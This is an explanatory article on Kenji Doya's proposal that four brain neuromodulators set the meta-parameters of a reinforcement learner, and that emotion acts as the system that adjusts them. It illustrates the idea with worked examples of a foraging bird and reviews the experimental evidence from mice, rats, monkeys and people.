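# Neuromodulator-like meta-parameters and emotion in learning agents

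## The settings that govern a learning agent, and what is meant by emotion and mood

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent (an animal, a robot or a program) can learn from reward which actions to take, without a teacher to show it the right ones. Every such agent has a few settings, or meta-parameters, that determine how much a surprising outcome changes its estimates, how much weight it gives to distant rewards, and how random its choices are. In 1999 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that four chemicals the brain releases widely (dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine) carry the main quantities of such a learner, and that we can understand emotion as the system that adjusts them.

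### A forager and its learning rule

A bird lives on berries and knows two places to find them. A near bush has two berries and is one step of flight away. A far tree has four but is six steps away. A robot that collects empty cans from two rooms would face the same kind of choice.

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes problems of this kind with four terms. The state is the information the agent has about its situation, such as being on the perch or halfway to the tree. The reward is a single number the agent receives at each step, here the number of berries eaten. The policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Four steps into the flight to the tree, the agent receives no reward, but the value is high because the berries are two steps away.

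Rewards come from the world, but the bird has to estimate values from experience. It can do so by comparing what it expected before a step with what it has and expects after it:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the estimated value of the state the bird is leaving, r the reward it gets on the way, and V(next) the estimated value of the state it reaches. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks whatever still lies ahead. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error, also called the temporal difference error. It is positive when a step turns out better than the estimate and negative when it turns out worse. The bird then moves its old estimate by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

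V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Suppose the bird values approaching the near bush at 2, and one morning it finds three berries there and the trip ends. Then δ = 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, and with α at 0.1 the estimate rises to 2.1. An error can also arise before the bird finds a berry. If it leaves a state it values at 2 and arrives in one it values at 3, with γ at 0.9, then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, so the bird starts learning before it eats. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a drive home. A driver who forecast 30 minutes, but after 25 is stuck in traffic with another 25 to go, can revise the forecast towards 50 before arriving.

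Estimates alone do not settle what the bird does. For that it needs a rule of choice, and a common one is the softmax rule, which Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, write as

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

where Q(a) is the estimated value of taking action a, and the sum runs over all the available actions b. The inverse temperature β fixes how strictly the agent picks the option with the highest estimate. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at a very high β the best-looking action wins nearly every time.

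### What goes wrong when a setting is too high or too low

A reward that arrives on the k-th step is multiplied by γ^(k−1). If each trip is valued on its own, the near bush is worth 2 for any γ, because its berries come on the first step. The tree's four berries come on the sixth step and are worth 4γ⁵, which is about 2.36 if γ is 0.9 and about 1.31 if γ is 0.8. So the bird prefers the tree when γ is 0.9 and the bush when γ is 0.8, although the berries and its knowledge of both places are the same.

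A low γ therefore produces short-sighted behaviour. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, the discounted total is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This total is a rough measure of the agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead that it takes into account. *Meta-Learning*, a course chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), gives the corresponding rule of thumb that γ should be about 1 − 1/n if the goal is about n steps away.

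There are several reasons not to set γ close to 1. Schweighofer and Doya point out that discounting by γ is mathematically the same as not discounting but facing a constant 1−γ risk of death at each step, so a γ of 0.9 suits a creature with a one-in-ten chance of dying per step. An animal must also eat before it starves, long forecasts fail in an erratic world, and values become harder to learn as the horizon grows. The OIST chapter adds that a high γ can make rewards small relative to value estimates. If the bird gets about one berry per step and γ is 0.99, every state is worth about 100. Differences between these large estimates then dominate δ, and the berry the bird just ate barely affects it.

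γ is also a different sort of setting from α and β, because it enters into the definition of the goal. Change α or β and the best behaviour stays what it was, though the agent may find it sooner, later or never. Change γ and a different behaviour may become the best one.

The inverse temperature, β, governs the trade-off between exploitation (taking the option that currently looks best) and exploration (trying the others). With the tree valued at 2.36 and the bush at 2, the bird chooses the tree on 59% of its trips when β is 1 and on 97% when β is 10. If β stays low, the bird keeps visiting the poorer site often, long after it has learned which one that is. If β is high from the start, one unlucky visit to the tree can keep the bird from ever going back and correcting its estimate. The usual remedy, called annealing, is to start with a low β and raise it as the bird gains experience.

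Because β multiplies the values, doubling every reward has exactly the same effect on settled choices as doubling β. Someone who observes only the bird's choices cannot tell the two apart, which complicates any experiment that tries to estimate β from behaviour.

With a learning rate of α, an estimate that follows the rule above is a running average in which older visits count for less, and an α of about 1/N averages over roughly the last N visits. Learning is slow when α is too low, but too high an α makes the estimate follow random variation in the rewards. Suppose the near bush yields either nothing or four berries, with equal odds. With α at 0.5, the estimate keeps swinging by about 1.2 berries around the true average of 2, and with α at 0.1, by about half a berry. The estimate never fully settles while α stays fixed. In a small test problem of Sutton and Barto's with α fixed at 0.1,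 the estimates came about as close to the true values as they ever would within the first 100 runs, then kept fluctuating.

In a world that never changes, the bird could set α to one over the number of visits, which gives every visit equal weight. But if the bush dies after a hundred visits that each yielded two berries, this bird needs another hundred empty visits to halve its estimate, while a bird with α fixed at 0.1 needs only seven. No single learning rate suits both a stable world and a changing one, which is the best reason for wanting a learner that can adjust its own.

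### What an agent learns, and the settings under which it learns

The estimates V and Q are what the bird learns. The settings α, β and γ are conditions under which it learns them; engineers also call them hyperparameters. If the bird moves to another wood, its estimates for the old bush and tree are useless, while a sensible learning rate may serve it just as well as before. The error δ belongs with neither group, since it is a signal that the agent computes afresh at every step. (In Doya's scheme dopamine carries this signal, while serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine carry γ, β and α.)

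A setting can stay fixed, follow a timetable, or respond to events. Schweighofer and Doya wrote in 2003 that experimenters commonly tuned the values by hand, often with a schedule that lowered α and raised β over time. Such a schedule will have made the bird rigid by the hundredth trip, whether or not the bush has died in the meantime. If the settings respond to events instead, a run of large errors, for instance, might push α back up. Only this last arrangement resembles emotion, which also comes and goes with events.

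### Neuromodulators and the case for a broadcast

Neurons pass signals to other neurons by releasing chemicals at junctions called synapses. Often the chemical quickly excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. A neuromodulator can also, or instead, change how a neuron responds to its other inputs, or how readily its connections change with use, a property called plasticity. The effect depends on the receptor the neuromodulator binds to. Dopamine acts through at least five types of receptor, so a rise in dopamine can have different effects in different places.

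The neurons that make the four chemicals in Doya's proposal are in small clusters deep in the brain. The table lists their locations, drawn from *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* (2021) and the OIST chapter.

| Neuromodulator | Main clusters of neurons |
|---|---|
| Dopamine | Substantia nigra pars compacta and ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain |
| Serotonin | Dorsal and median raphe nuclei, in the brainstem |
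| Noradrenaline (norepinephrine) | Locus coeruleus, in the brainstem |
| Acetylcholine | Nucleus basalis of Meynert and septum, in the forebrain; pedunculopontine nucleus, in the brainstem |

*Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* (2017) puts the clusters at only thousands of neurons in rodents and tens of thousands in humans, with fibres running to broad areas of the nervous system. Sutton and Barto give a figure of roughly 500,000 synaptic contacts for a single dopamine neuron. A small number of cells with such wide reach is better suited to sending one number everywhere than to sending a different message to each target. Since α, β, γ and δ are each a single number needed wherever learning or choice goes on, the anatomy is a good, though limited, argument that they are broadcast.

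More recent anatomical work shows that neuromodulatory projections can be selective. The locus coeruleus sends fibres to areas ranging from the cortex to the spinal cord, but *Research progress on the role of the locus coeruleus in cognitive function* (2026) reports that different parts of it serve different targets. In rodents, one group of its neurons supplies the prefrontal cortex but not the motor cortex. According to *Function of Selective Neuromodulatory Projections in the Mammalian Cerebral Cortex* (2018), acetylcholine neurons project rather selectively to the sensory areas while noradrenaline neurons project there widely, and the pattern is reversed in the prefrontal cortex.

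*Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* (2026) concludes from a computer model of rat cortex that the picture of all the fibres from one cluster acting at once, with effects across whole regions, needs rethinking. When acetylcholine spread through the simulated tissue at high levels, the circuit's activity became completely and lastingly desynchronised, which does not match earlier experiments. The model fitted those experiments better when acetylcholine was released at synapses or spread only weakly. The brain may well have several learning rates, one for sights and another for smells, whereas the textbook agent has a single α.

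Neuromodulator neurons also signal on different timescales. Their phasic activity comes in brief bursts, usually in response to some input, while their tonic activity is a background level that changes slowly and gradually. If the bird finds an unexpected berry, a burst could mark that one event, whereas the background level could drift over a morning of poor feeding. A natural hypothesis about function is that bursts correspond to a signal such as δ, which changes at every step, and slow levels to settings that must hold over many choices. The terms phasic and tonic themselves describe only the timing.

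### Emotion, mood, valence and appraisal

Philosophers and scientists have no agreed definition of emotion, but they largely agree that a typical emotion has several parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker judges the bear dangerous, their heart speeds up, their eyes widen, their attention narrows to the bear, they feel an urge to flee, and the experience is unpleasant. The psychologist Klaus Scherer's *What are emotions?* (2005) defines an emotion as an episode in which all or most of five systems change together in response to an event that the organism evaluates as relevant to its major concerns. These systems handle evaluation, bodily regulation, readiness for action, outward expression and feeling. A looser working definition is that an emotion is a fairly brief state, set off by an evaluated event,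 that changes many processes at once. For example, when a hawk's shadow frightens a bird, the bird freezes, its heart races, and it briefly loses interest in berries.

Appraisal is the evaluation that starts this process. It is fast and can be automatic. Appraisal explains why the same thing can provoke different emotions. A tiger on the path causes fear, but a tiger seen from the safety of a safari may cause excitement. The psychologist Magda Arnold, who began the scientific study of appraisal's structure in 1960, held that people appraise events as good or bad, present or absent, and easy or hard to attain or avoid. By that standard, δ is a limited appraisal. It measures how much better or worse an outcome is than expected, but not whether the bird can do anything about it.

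Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. In *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust (2026) reports broad agreement that valence is what emotions, moods and related states have in common. Valence can differ from the sign of the prediction error δ, though the two are easy to confuse. If a bird expects four berries and finds three, its prediction error is negative, but eating the three berries may still be pleasant.

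There is less agreement about mood. Scherer describes moods as diffuse, low-intensity states that often have no apparent cause, involve little coordination among the five systems, and last for hours or even days. A 1980 psychiatric manual compared emotion to weather and mood to climate. But Rust notes that the American Psychological Association still lists "a short-lived emotional state" as one of its two definitions of mood. The definition that best fits the models is a longer-lasting affective state that need not be about any one event, such as a bird's listlessness after a bad week.

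All of this leaves open whether an emotion has to be felt. Scherer treats feeling as one of five components of emotion, and thinks William James caused more than a century of confusion in 1884 by asking what an emotion is when the real question was what a feeling is. Others, including the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, would reserve the word for conscious experience. One practical reason for this view is that the circuits that make an animal freeze may be distinct from those behind the experience of fear, so a drug aimed at freezing could miss what patients suffer from. Opponents reply that nobody applies this standard to memory. Researchers credit a monkey with recognising a picture when it looks longer at new pictures than at old ones, without requiring proof that it is aware of remembering.

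The dispute is partly about words, and the term "functional emotion" avoids that part. It means a state that plays some of the roles of an emotion, with no claim that anyone feels it. If a robot's β and γ both shift after a collision, observation can answer the functional questions of what triggered the change, how many processes it altered, and how long it lasted. Whether changes in two parameters are enough to justify the term is disputed, and even a complete log of them would not establish whether the robot felt anything.

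## Doya's proposal: four brain chemicals as four terms of a learning rule

In the late 1990s most learning robots worked only in the laboratory. In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, Doya (1999) attributed this to their need for an expert to tune their settings, usually by trial and error, because the values that work differ from task to task. Even very primitive animals adjust to unfamiliar surroundings without such help. Doya took this as a sign that the brain can adjust its own settings, called this ability metalearning, and suggested that the four widely released neuromodulators provide it.

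The text is a two-page conference abstract, and each chemical gets one line:

| Neuromodulator | Role | Term of the learning rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | encodes | δ, the reward prediction error |
| Serotonin | controls | γ, the discount factor |
| Noradrenaline | controls | β, the inverse temperature |
| Acetylcholine | controls | α, the learning rate |

Doya based the list on "a large body of neurobiological data" and on modelling work, without naming any of it. From October 1999 Doya directed a research project with the same title, according to Doya's web page, *Kenji Doya*. A longer 2002 paper, *Metalearning and Neuromodulation*, gave the reasons for the list.

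### The same berry under different settings

Suppose the bird stops at a hedge it values at 1, eats one berry there, and flies on to a clearing it values at 2. Then r = 1, V(now) = 1 and V(next) = 2. With γ at 0.9, δ = 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 1.8, compared with 1.0 when γ is 0.5. If Doya is right that serotonin raises γ, a bird with more serotonin gets a larger prediction error from the same berry.

The learning rate, α, determines what fraction of that error the bird adds to the hedge's value. With α at 0.1, the value rises from 1 to 1.18 for the far-sighted bird and to 1.10 for the short-sighted one. With α at 0.5, it rises to 1.90 and 1.50.

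The inverse temperature, β, then controls how strongly the bird favors the option with the higher estimated value. The bird picks an option it values at 1 over one it values at 0 with a probability of 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 5.

Now let the bird choose between the hedge and a ditch that it values at 1. Before it found the berry, the two were equal and it would have picked the hedge half the time, whatever its settings. Afterwards its choices depend heavily on them:

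| γ | α | New value of the hedge | Chooses the hedge, β = 1 | Chooses the hedge, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 52% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 62% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.18 | 54% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.90 | 71% | 99% |

One berry leaves the first bird almost indifferent and the last almost certain to go back.

Changes in acetylcholine (α) and noradrenaline (β) can affect a choice in the same way, so experimenters could not tell them apart from that choice alone. With γ at 0.9, α at 0.1 and β at 1, the bird chooses the hedge 54% of the time, and raising either α or β fivefold increases this to 71%. Experimenters could distinguish the two by offering a choice between two other sites that the bird values differently and has not visited that day. A higher β would immediately make the bird more likely to choose the site it values more, while a higher α would not change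 that choice.

### The evidence for each assignment

The evidence was strongest for dopamine. *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, published the year before Doya's abstract, describes recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys during learning. The neurons behaved as δ should. They responded to rewards in early trials, when the monkeys could not yet predict them, and responded less as the rewards became predictable. They also responded when a reward came at an unexpected time, and their activity dropped when an expected reward failed to arrive.

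In their review *The Neuropharmacology of Implicit Learning*, Uddén, Folia and Petersson (2010) called the account of dopamine in Doya's 2002 paper uncontroversial. But the account fits less well when outcomes are worse than expected. Dopamine neurons fire slowly even at rest, so a drop in firing can signal disappointment only weakly, as Doya (2008) noted in *Modulators of decision making*. Serotonin neurons might carry the missing negative signal, but Doya found little direct evidence that they do. A better candidate was the lateral habenula, a small structure whose neurons respond in the opposite way to dopamine neurons and can inhibit them.

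The case for serotonin rested on impulsiveness. Uddén and colleagues explain that low serotonin goes with weak inhibition of behaviour and a preference for small immediate rewards over larger delayed ones. A low γ produces the same preference, but so could weak inhibition, because an animal that cannot hold back a movement will take the sooner reward even if it values the later one as highly as ever. In 2008 Doya described the results of lesion and drug studies as "by no means simple", possibly because the serotonin system regulates itself through feedback and so counteracts the experimenter's intervention.

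It is also unclear whether animals have a γ for serotonin to set. Discounting by γ reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for every step of delay. In a 2008 review, Doya notes that animals and people are more sensitive to differences between short delays than between long ones. He writes that this is described well by a hyperbolic curve, which divides a reward by 1 + Kd for a delay of d. With K at 1, two berries one step away are worth 2/2 = 1, and four berries six steps away are worth 4/7, or about 0.57, so the bird prefers the near ones. If both are ten steps further off, they are worth about 0.17 and 0.24, and the bird prefers the far ones. No fixed γ can produce this reversal, because ten more steps would multiply both values by the same γ¹⁰. Serotonin could perhaps set K instead, which would keep the horizon adjustable, but the simple formula for δ depends on discounting by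 γ and would have to change.

For noradrenaline, *Control of exploitation-exploration meta-parameter in reinforcement learning* (2002) credits Usher and colleagues with suggesting in 1999 that neurons in the locus coeruleus control the balance between exploration and exploitation. The supporting data came from primates performing perceptual tasks such as visual discrimination. Uddén and colleagues considered it an open question whether these neurons play the same role in higher cognition.

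The assignment also doesn't say whether noradrenaline raises or lowers β. According to the OIST chapter, researchers have linked bursts of noradrenaline to picking the best response, which would mean a high β, and high background levels to exploration, which would mean a low β. The hypothesis that noradrenaline controls β is compatible with both findings, so to be testable it has to specify whether bursts and background levels each raise or lower β.

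The argument for acetylcholine was the least specific. Acetylcholine influences long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that many neuroscientists regard as a basis of memory, so it might set how fast memories change. Uddén and colleagues object that long-term potentiation also depends on receptors for another transmitter, glutamate, and that dopamine influences it too. They think this part of the model is probably too simple.

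Anatomy is also a problem for the proposal. According to Doya's 2008 review, reward predictions are learned in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. But Uddén and colleagues write that neither the noradrenaline system nor the acetylcholine system sends fibres directly there. The striatum has acetylcholine neurons of its own, but they supply it locally rather than broadcasting a learning rate from one cluster to the whole brain.

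### One signal and three settings

Doya writes that dopamine "encodes" a quantity, the error δ, while serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine each "control" one. The formula for δ specifies the error at every step, so an experimenter can calculate it for each trial and compare it with a recording from dopamine neurons.

The learning rule does not yield such a prediction for the other three chemicals. It contains γ, β and α, but does not determine what their values should be at a given time. Doya wrote only that reinforcement learning theory offers "a clue" to how an agent should adjust them. An experimenter can raise or lower serotonin and see whether the animal becomes more or less patient. A positive result would show that serotonin affects the animal's time horizon, but not that the brain adjusts serotonin to get the horizon right, which metalearning requires. Schweighofer and Doya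 proposed a method for such adjustment in 2003.

The good evidence for dopamine does little to show that neuromodulators adjust a learner's settings, because learning from δ is ordinary learning. Monkeys whose α, β and γ never changed from birth could still have dopamine neurons that signal prediction errors. Doya's abstract also lists model complexity, roughly how detailed a model the learner builds, alongside learning rates as an example of what engineers have to tune, but it assigns no neuromodulator to model complexity.

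In the 1999 version, Doya applied the softmax rule to δ itself, so the bird compares the δ it would get from each available action. The probabilities are the same as with the values Q, because V(now) is the same for every action and cancels out. But if dopamine carries this δ, it should affect how the animal chooses as well as how it learns from the result.

### How the four should affect one another

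Doya wrote in 1999 that the hypotheses lead to predictions about the right balance between the levels of the four chemicals, and the 2002 paper discussed how the chemicals interact. Several of these interactions follow from the equations alone.

Serotonin should change dopamine responses, because γ is part of the formula for δ. At the hedge, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 took δ from 1.0 to 1.8. If the bird instead eats its berry at the hedge but expects harm ahead, with V(next) at −2, the same rise takes δ from −1.0 to −1.8. More serotonin should therefore strengthen dopamine responses when the bird expects reward and weaken them when it expects harm. The effect should fade as the bird relearns the value of the hedge under the new γ, which brings δ back to zero. An experimenter might therefore measure a large effect on the first day and none after a month.

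A change in γ also alters how consistently the bird picks the richer site. If one site yields 1 berry per step forever and another yields 1.1, their values differ by 1 when γ is 0.9 and by 10 when γ is 0.99. With β at 1, the bird picks the richer site 73% of the time in the first case and more than 99.9% of the time in the second. If serotonin rises without a compensating change in noradrenaline, the bird almost stops exploring. To explore as much as before, it would need a β one tenth as large.

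The learning rule multiplies acetylcholine's term, α, by dopamine's term, δ. A drug that doubled every δ would have the same effect on learning as doubling α, and Uddén and colleagues therefore predict from the model that a moderate rise in dopamine should speed up learning. This holds only if the drug multiplies δ. A drug that added a constant to δ would leave the bird with wrong estimates, however long it practised.

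The chemicals also influence one another's release. Uddén and colleagues report that serotonin can either increase or decrease dopamine release. In the striatum, dopamine increases acetylcholine release through one type of receptor and decreases it through another. Serotonin's effect on dopamine resembles what the learning rule implies, but it supports the rule only weakly unless the direction of the effect depends on whether the animal expects something good or bad. For experimenters, these links are mainly a problem, since a drug aimed at one chemical may change behaviour through another. Uddén and colleagues think that only studies of several systems at once can separate these effects.

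### What the settings should respond to

Doya's 2008 review is more explicit about when each setting should change. The horizon should be longer when the environment is predictable, which depends partly on the agent's skill. For example, a good surfer can plan several moves ahead on a wave that would knock over a novice. Deadlines such as nightfall should also limit the horizon.

An animal in a familiar and reliable place has little need to explore or learn. If it suspects the place has changed, it should do more of both, which means a lower β and a higher α. If it can no longer predict far ahead, γ should fall as well. A single judgement about the situation would then change three settings together. This part of the theory looks most like emotion, although Doya does not make the comparison in the review. Doya adds that after an abrupt change it may be better to discard what was learned and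 start over, or to switch to a different set of learned responses. Some researchers connect noradrenaline with such resets, which is a different role from setting β.

The 2008 review no longer matches each chemical to one term. It still links serotonin to patience and noradrenaline to exploration, but it now also links dopamine to effort. In one experiment, rats could climb a higher wall for a larger reward, and a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor made them less likely to do so. The review also reports a proposal that the background level of dopamine represents how much reward an animal forgoes by being idle, which would give dopamine a role as a slowly changing setting. The review discusses learning rate in connection with the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, and mentions acetylcholine only in passing.

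Doya judged the overall evidence "rather equivocal". Other modellers have reassigned α, and *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* cites one model that assigns it to serotonin and another that assigns it to noradrenaline. OIST's Systems Neurobiology Group nevertheless lists the original roles for serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine on its web page.

### Emotion as the metalearning system

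The 1999 abstract ends with three sentences on emotion. Doya wrote that neurobiologists had so far concentrated on emotions as "emergency programs" such as escaping and freezing, but that their effect on learning and thinking was also highly important. Doya proposed treating emotion as the metalearning system, and studies of learning theory, autonomous agents and neuromodulators could then inform one another.

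Doya gave no example, but the bird can illustrate the idea. When a hawk's shadow passes, the emergency programme makes the bird freeze. If emotion also adjusts learning, the fright might raise α for the next hour, so that the bird quickly learns which clearings are dangerous. It might also lower γ, so that the bird values a berry within reach more than a tree full of berries across the valley.

The claim that emotion is the metalearning system is much stronger than the claim that emotions affect learning, and the abstract gives no argument for it. A bird whose learning rate falls a little with each of a hundred uneventful visits to a bush is adjusting its own learning, but most people would not call this an emotion. Fear also does more than adjust a learning rule, since it changes heart rate and posture. Doya does not say which combination of settings would amount to fear or joy, what kind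 of evaluation would trigger it, or how long it would last. The abstract also does not address whether such a state is felt.

In the same year, *The Neuromodulatory Basis of Emotion* (Fellous, 1999) reviewed evidence that neuromodulators shape emotional behaviour in each of three brain structures involved in emotion (the hypothalamus, the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex). Fellous started from these structures, whereas Doya started from a learning rule and arrived at emotion. The review gives some independent support to the link between neuromodulators and emotion, but not to the identification of emotion with metalearning.

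Doya also claims that many affective and mental disorders result from a "runaway" of learning systems. The abstract doesn't name a disorder or describe a mechanism, but the equations show how a small fault could grow. Suppose the bird eats one berry at every step and γ is 0.9, so the correct value of its situation is 10. Now suppose a fault subtracts 1.5 from every error signal. The estimate stops changing when 1 + 0.9V − V − 1.5 = 0, which gives V = −5. The bird eats as much as before but expects the future to be bad, because with γ at 0.9, a constant fault of 1.5 lowers the estimate by 15. Experiments would have to test whether any patient's illness works this way.

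## What experiments since 2002 show about the four assignments

Dopamine's role as the prediction error has held up best of the four assignments, although newer experiments also link dopamine to the learning rate and the time horizon. Serotonin affects how long animals wait for a reward, but a change in γ explains only some of those results, and serotonin also affects learning speed. There is less direct evidence on noradrenaline and acetylcholine, and the leading theories of both now differ from Doya's list.

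Much of the new evidence comes from optogenetics. Researchers genetically alter one type of neuron to respond to light, then use a thin optical fibre in the brain to switch on only those neurons for a second or less. Drugs, by comparison, act for hours and often affect several chemicals at once.

### Dopamine

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) supports the prediction-error account at the level of wiring. It describes a loop between dopamine neurons in the midbrain and neurons in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum. When the experimenters stimulated the accumbens neurons, the response of the dopamine neurons closely matched γV(next) − V(now). Long, steady stimulation gave the clearest test. If the value stays at V and no reward arrives, the error should be γV − V = −(1−γ)V, which is negative and falls as V grows. The dopamine response settled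 below zero, and it settled lower when the stimulation was faster.

The dopamine response in this circuit has a rise and a dip, and the ratio of the rise's area to the dip's area gives the discount factor, γ. Serotonin might still alter that ratio, but the circuit does not need a separate serotonin signal to discount.

Dopamine neurons also differ in their γ. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, taught mice that four odours predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. If all the neurons used the same γ, their responses would shrink with delay at the same rate. Among the 50 neurons analysed, some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. The estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A neuron one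 standard deviation below the average gives a reward 3.75 seconds away about 2% of its full weight, and a neuron one standard deviation above gives it about 38%.

The team also recorded 43 of these neurons on the same day while the mice travelled along a virtual track. The discount factors from the two tasks correlated at 0.45, which suggests that γ is partly a fixed property of each cell. Such a brain could lengthen its horizon by relying more on cells with a high γ, without changing any cell's γ. Serotonin might control how much it relies on them, but this would be a different mechanism from the one Doya proposed.

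A mixture of discount factors also solves a problem with Doya's formula. Animals reverse their preferences as rewards move further into the future, and no single γ can produce this reversal. Suppose the bird averages two estimates, one with γ at 0.5 and one with γ at 0.95. Two berries on the first step are worth 2 and four berries on the sixth are worth about 1.6, so it prefers the two berries. If both rewards come ten steps later, they are worth about 0.6 and 0.9, so it prefers the four. Each estimate discounts exponentially, as the learning rule requires. Masset and colleagues found that exponential curves fitted their single neurons better than hyperbolic ones did.

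In rats, the reward time horizon of dopamine signals also depends on where in the striatum they occur. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) found the longest horizons in the lower striatum and the shortest in its upper outer part.

The most direct challenge to the dopamine assignment concerns α. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, asked whether a burst of dopamine acts as the error or determines how much the animal learns from an error. Thirsty mice heard a half-second tone and received sweetened water one second after it ended, whatever they did. Over hundreds of trials they learned to collect the water sooner, partly by licking in advance.

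When a mouse licks before the water arrives, it is already close to its best performance, so its errors tend to be negative; otherwise they tend to be positive. The experimenters used light to roughly double the dopamine response to water, and in one group they did this only on trials with advance licking. If dopamine is the error (δ), the extra dopamine should reinforce the licking. But if dopamine sets the learning rate (α), it should magnify an error that is negative on average, and the mouse should lick less. For example, if the error is −0.2, adding 1 to δ makes it +0.8, which strengthens licking, while doubling α makes the same negative error weaken licking twice as much.

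The five mice that received the stimulation on trials with advance licking ended up licking less. Six others, which received it only on trials without advance licking, ended up licking more. Both results are consistent with dopamine acting as a learning rate. But in another four mice, stimulation three to five times as strong as the natural response increased licking instead of reducing it, as expected if dopamine acts as an error signal. Coddington and colleagues note that stimulation this strong is common in the field, so some of the causal evidence for dopamine as δ may come from unnaturally large dopamine signals.

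These groups were small and the task was simple. In the team's computer model, dopamine sets only the learning rate, yet the simulated dopamine signal comes to differ between expected and unexpected rewards, much as a prediction error would. Older recordings that show this pattern therefore cannot by themselves establish that dopamine is the prediction error δ.

Timing also affects learning speed. Standard models leave α free when a cue always predicts the reward, but *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) ties the speed of both behavioural and dopamine learning to the time between rewards. Any account of what sets α, whether it involves acetylcholine or dopamine, now has to explain this relationship.

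### Serotonin

Experiments in people and rats have found a link between serotonin and responses to delayed rewards. The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid it can get only from food, so researchers can temporarily lower a volunteer's serotonin with a low-protein diet and a drink that contains other amino acids but no tryptophan. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* reviews experiments in which people treated this way gave less weight to delayed rewards and tended to prefer small, early ones. In rats, serotonin neurons fired more while the animals kept waiting for food or water, and lower firing was associated with giving up too soon.

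Doya's group then used light to activate serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus of mice, and the mice held their noses in a port longer while waiting for a reward. The stimulation did not prolong nose-poking when no reward was due, so the mice probably did not simply find it pleasant.

A follow-up from the same group fits the assignment of serotonin to γ less well. In *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin*, Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2018) varied the chance that food would come at all. Stimulation lengthened the wait when the chance was 75%, but not when it was 50% or 25%. The discounted value of a reward R that comes with probability p after t steps is pRγ^t. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies this by about 1.8 for a five-step delay, whatever p is. If serotonin only raised γ, it should have made waiting more attractive at 50%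 as well.

The group instead proposed that serotonin signals how likely the animal thinks a reward is before it starts waiting. Suppose a mouse begins 75% sure of food, and half of the possible delivery times have passed without any. It should now be 60% sure, but if it had begun 95% sure, it would still be about 90% sure. This helps to explain why serotonin had more effect in the 2018 experiments when the delivery time was unpredictable. If food always comes at three seconds, a mouse that has received none by four seconds can conclude that none is coming, however confident it was at the start. The simple version does not explain why stimulation failed when the probability of reward was 50%, unless serotonin raises confidence only when confidence is already high.

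*Serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus encode probability rather than value* (Miyazaki, 2024) presented recordings from five mice in favour of this account. The laboratory that set out to test serotonin as γ now favours reward probability instead. The two are hard to tell apart from behaviour, since an animal may wait longer because it discounts less, is surer of the reward or expects a larger one.

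Other experiments connect serotonin with α. In *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty*, Grossman, Bari and Cohen (2022) had mice forage under changing conditions. They fitted the mice's choices with a model that estimates two forms of uncertainty and adjusts its learning rate accordingly. The activity of serotonin neurons tracked both forms. When the experimenters temporarily silenced these neurons, learning changed as the model predicted for an animal that could no longer adjust its learning rate. This experiment comes closer to testing metalearning than the waiting experiments do, because it bears on whether the animal adapts a setting to its situation.

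Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues (2018), in *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards*, reanalysed data from mice that chose between two ports, one with a 40% chance of water per trial and the other with 10%. The mice started each trial themselves. After a short pause, they mostly repeated a choice that had just been rewarded and switched after one that had not. After a pause of more than about seven seconds, their choices reflected many earlier outcomes. Stimulating serotonin neurons raised the learning rate, but the effect appeared only in choices after long pauses, so an analysis that pooled all the choices could easily have missed it. The study had only four mice with light-sensitive serotonin neurons and four controls.

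Surprise may explain both sets of findings. Matias, Lottem and colleagues, in *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility*, found that serotonin neurons in mice respond to positive and negative prediction errors alike. Such a signal could set how much an animal learns, but not in which direction. However, *Dorsal raphe neurons integrate the values of reward amount* (2024) reports neurons in monkeys that combined the amount, delay and uncertainty of an offer in line with the animals' preferences. These neurons then responded to the outcome with a signed prediction error, which Doya had assigned to dopamine. The dorsal raphe also contains neurons that do not make serotonin, which may explain some of the disagreement.

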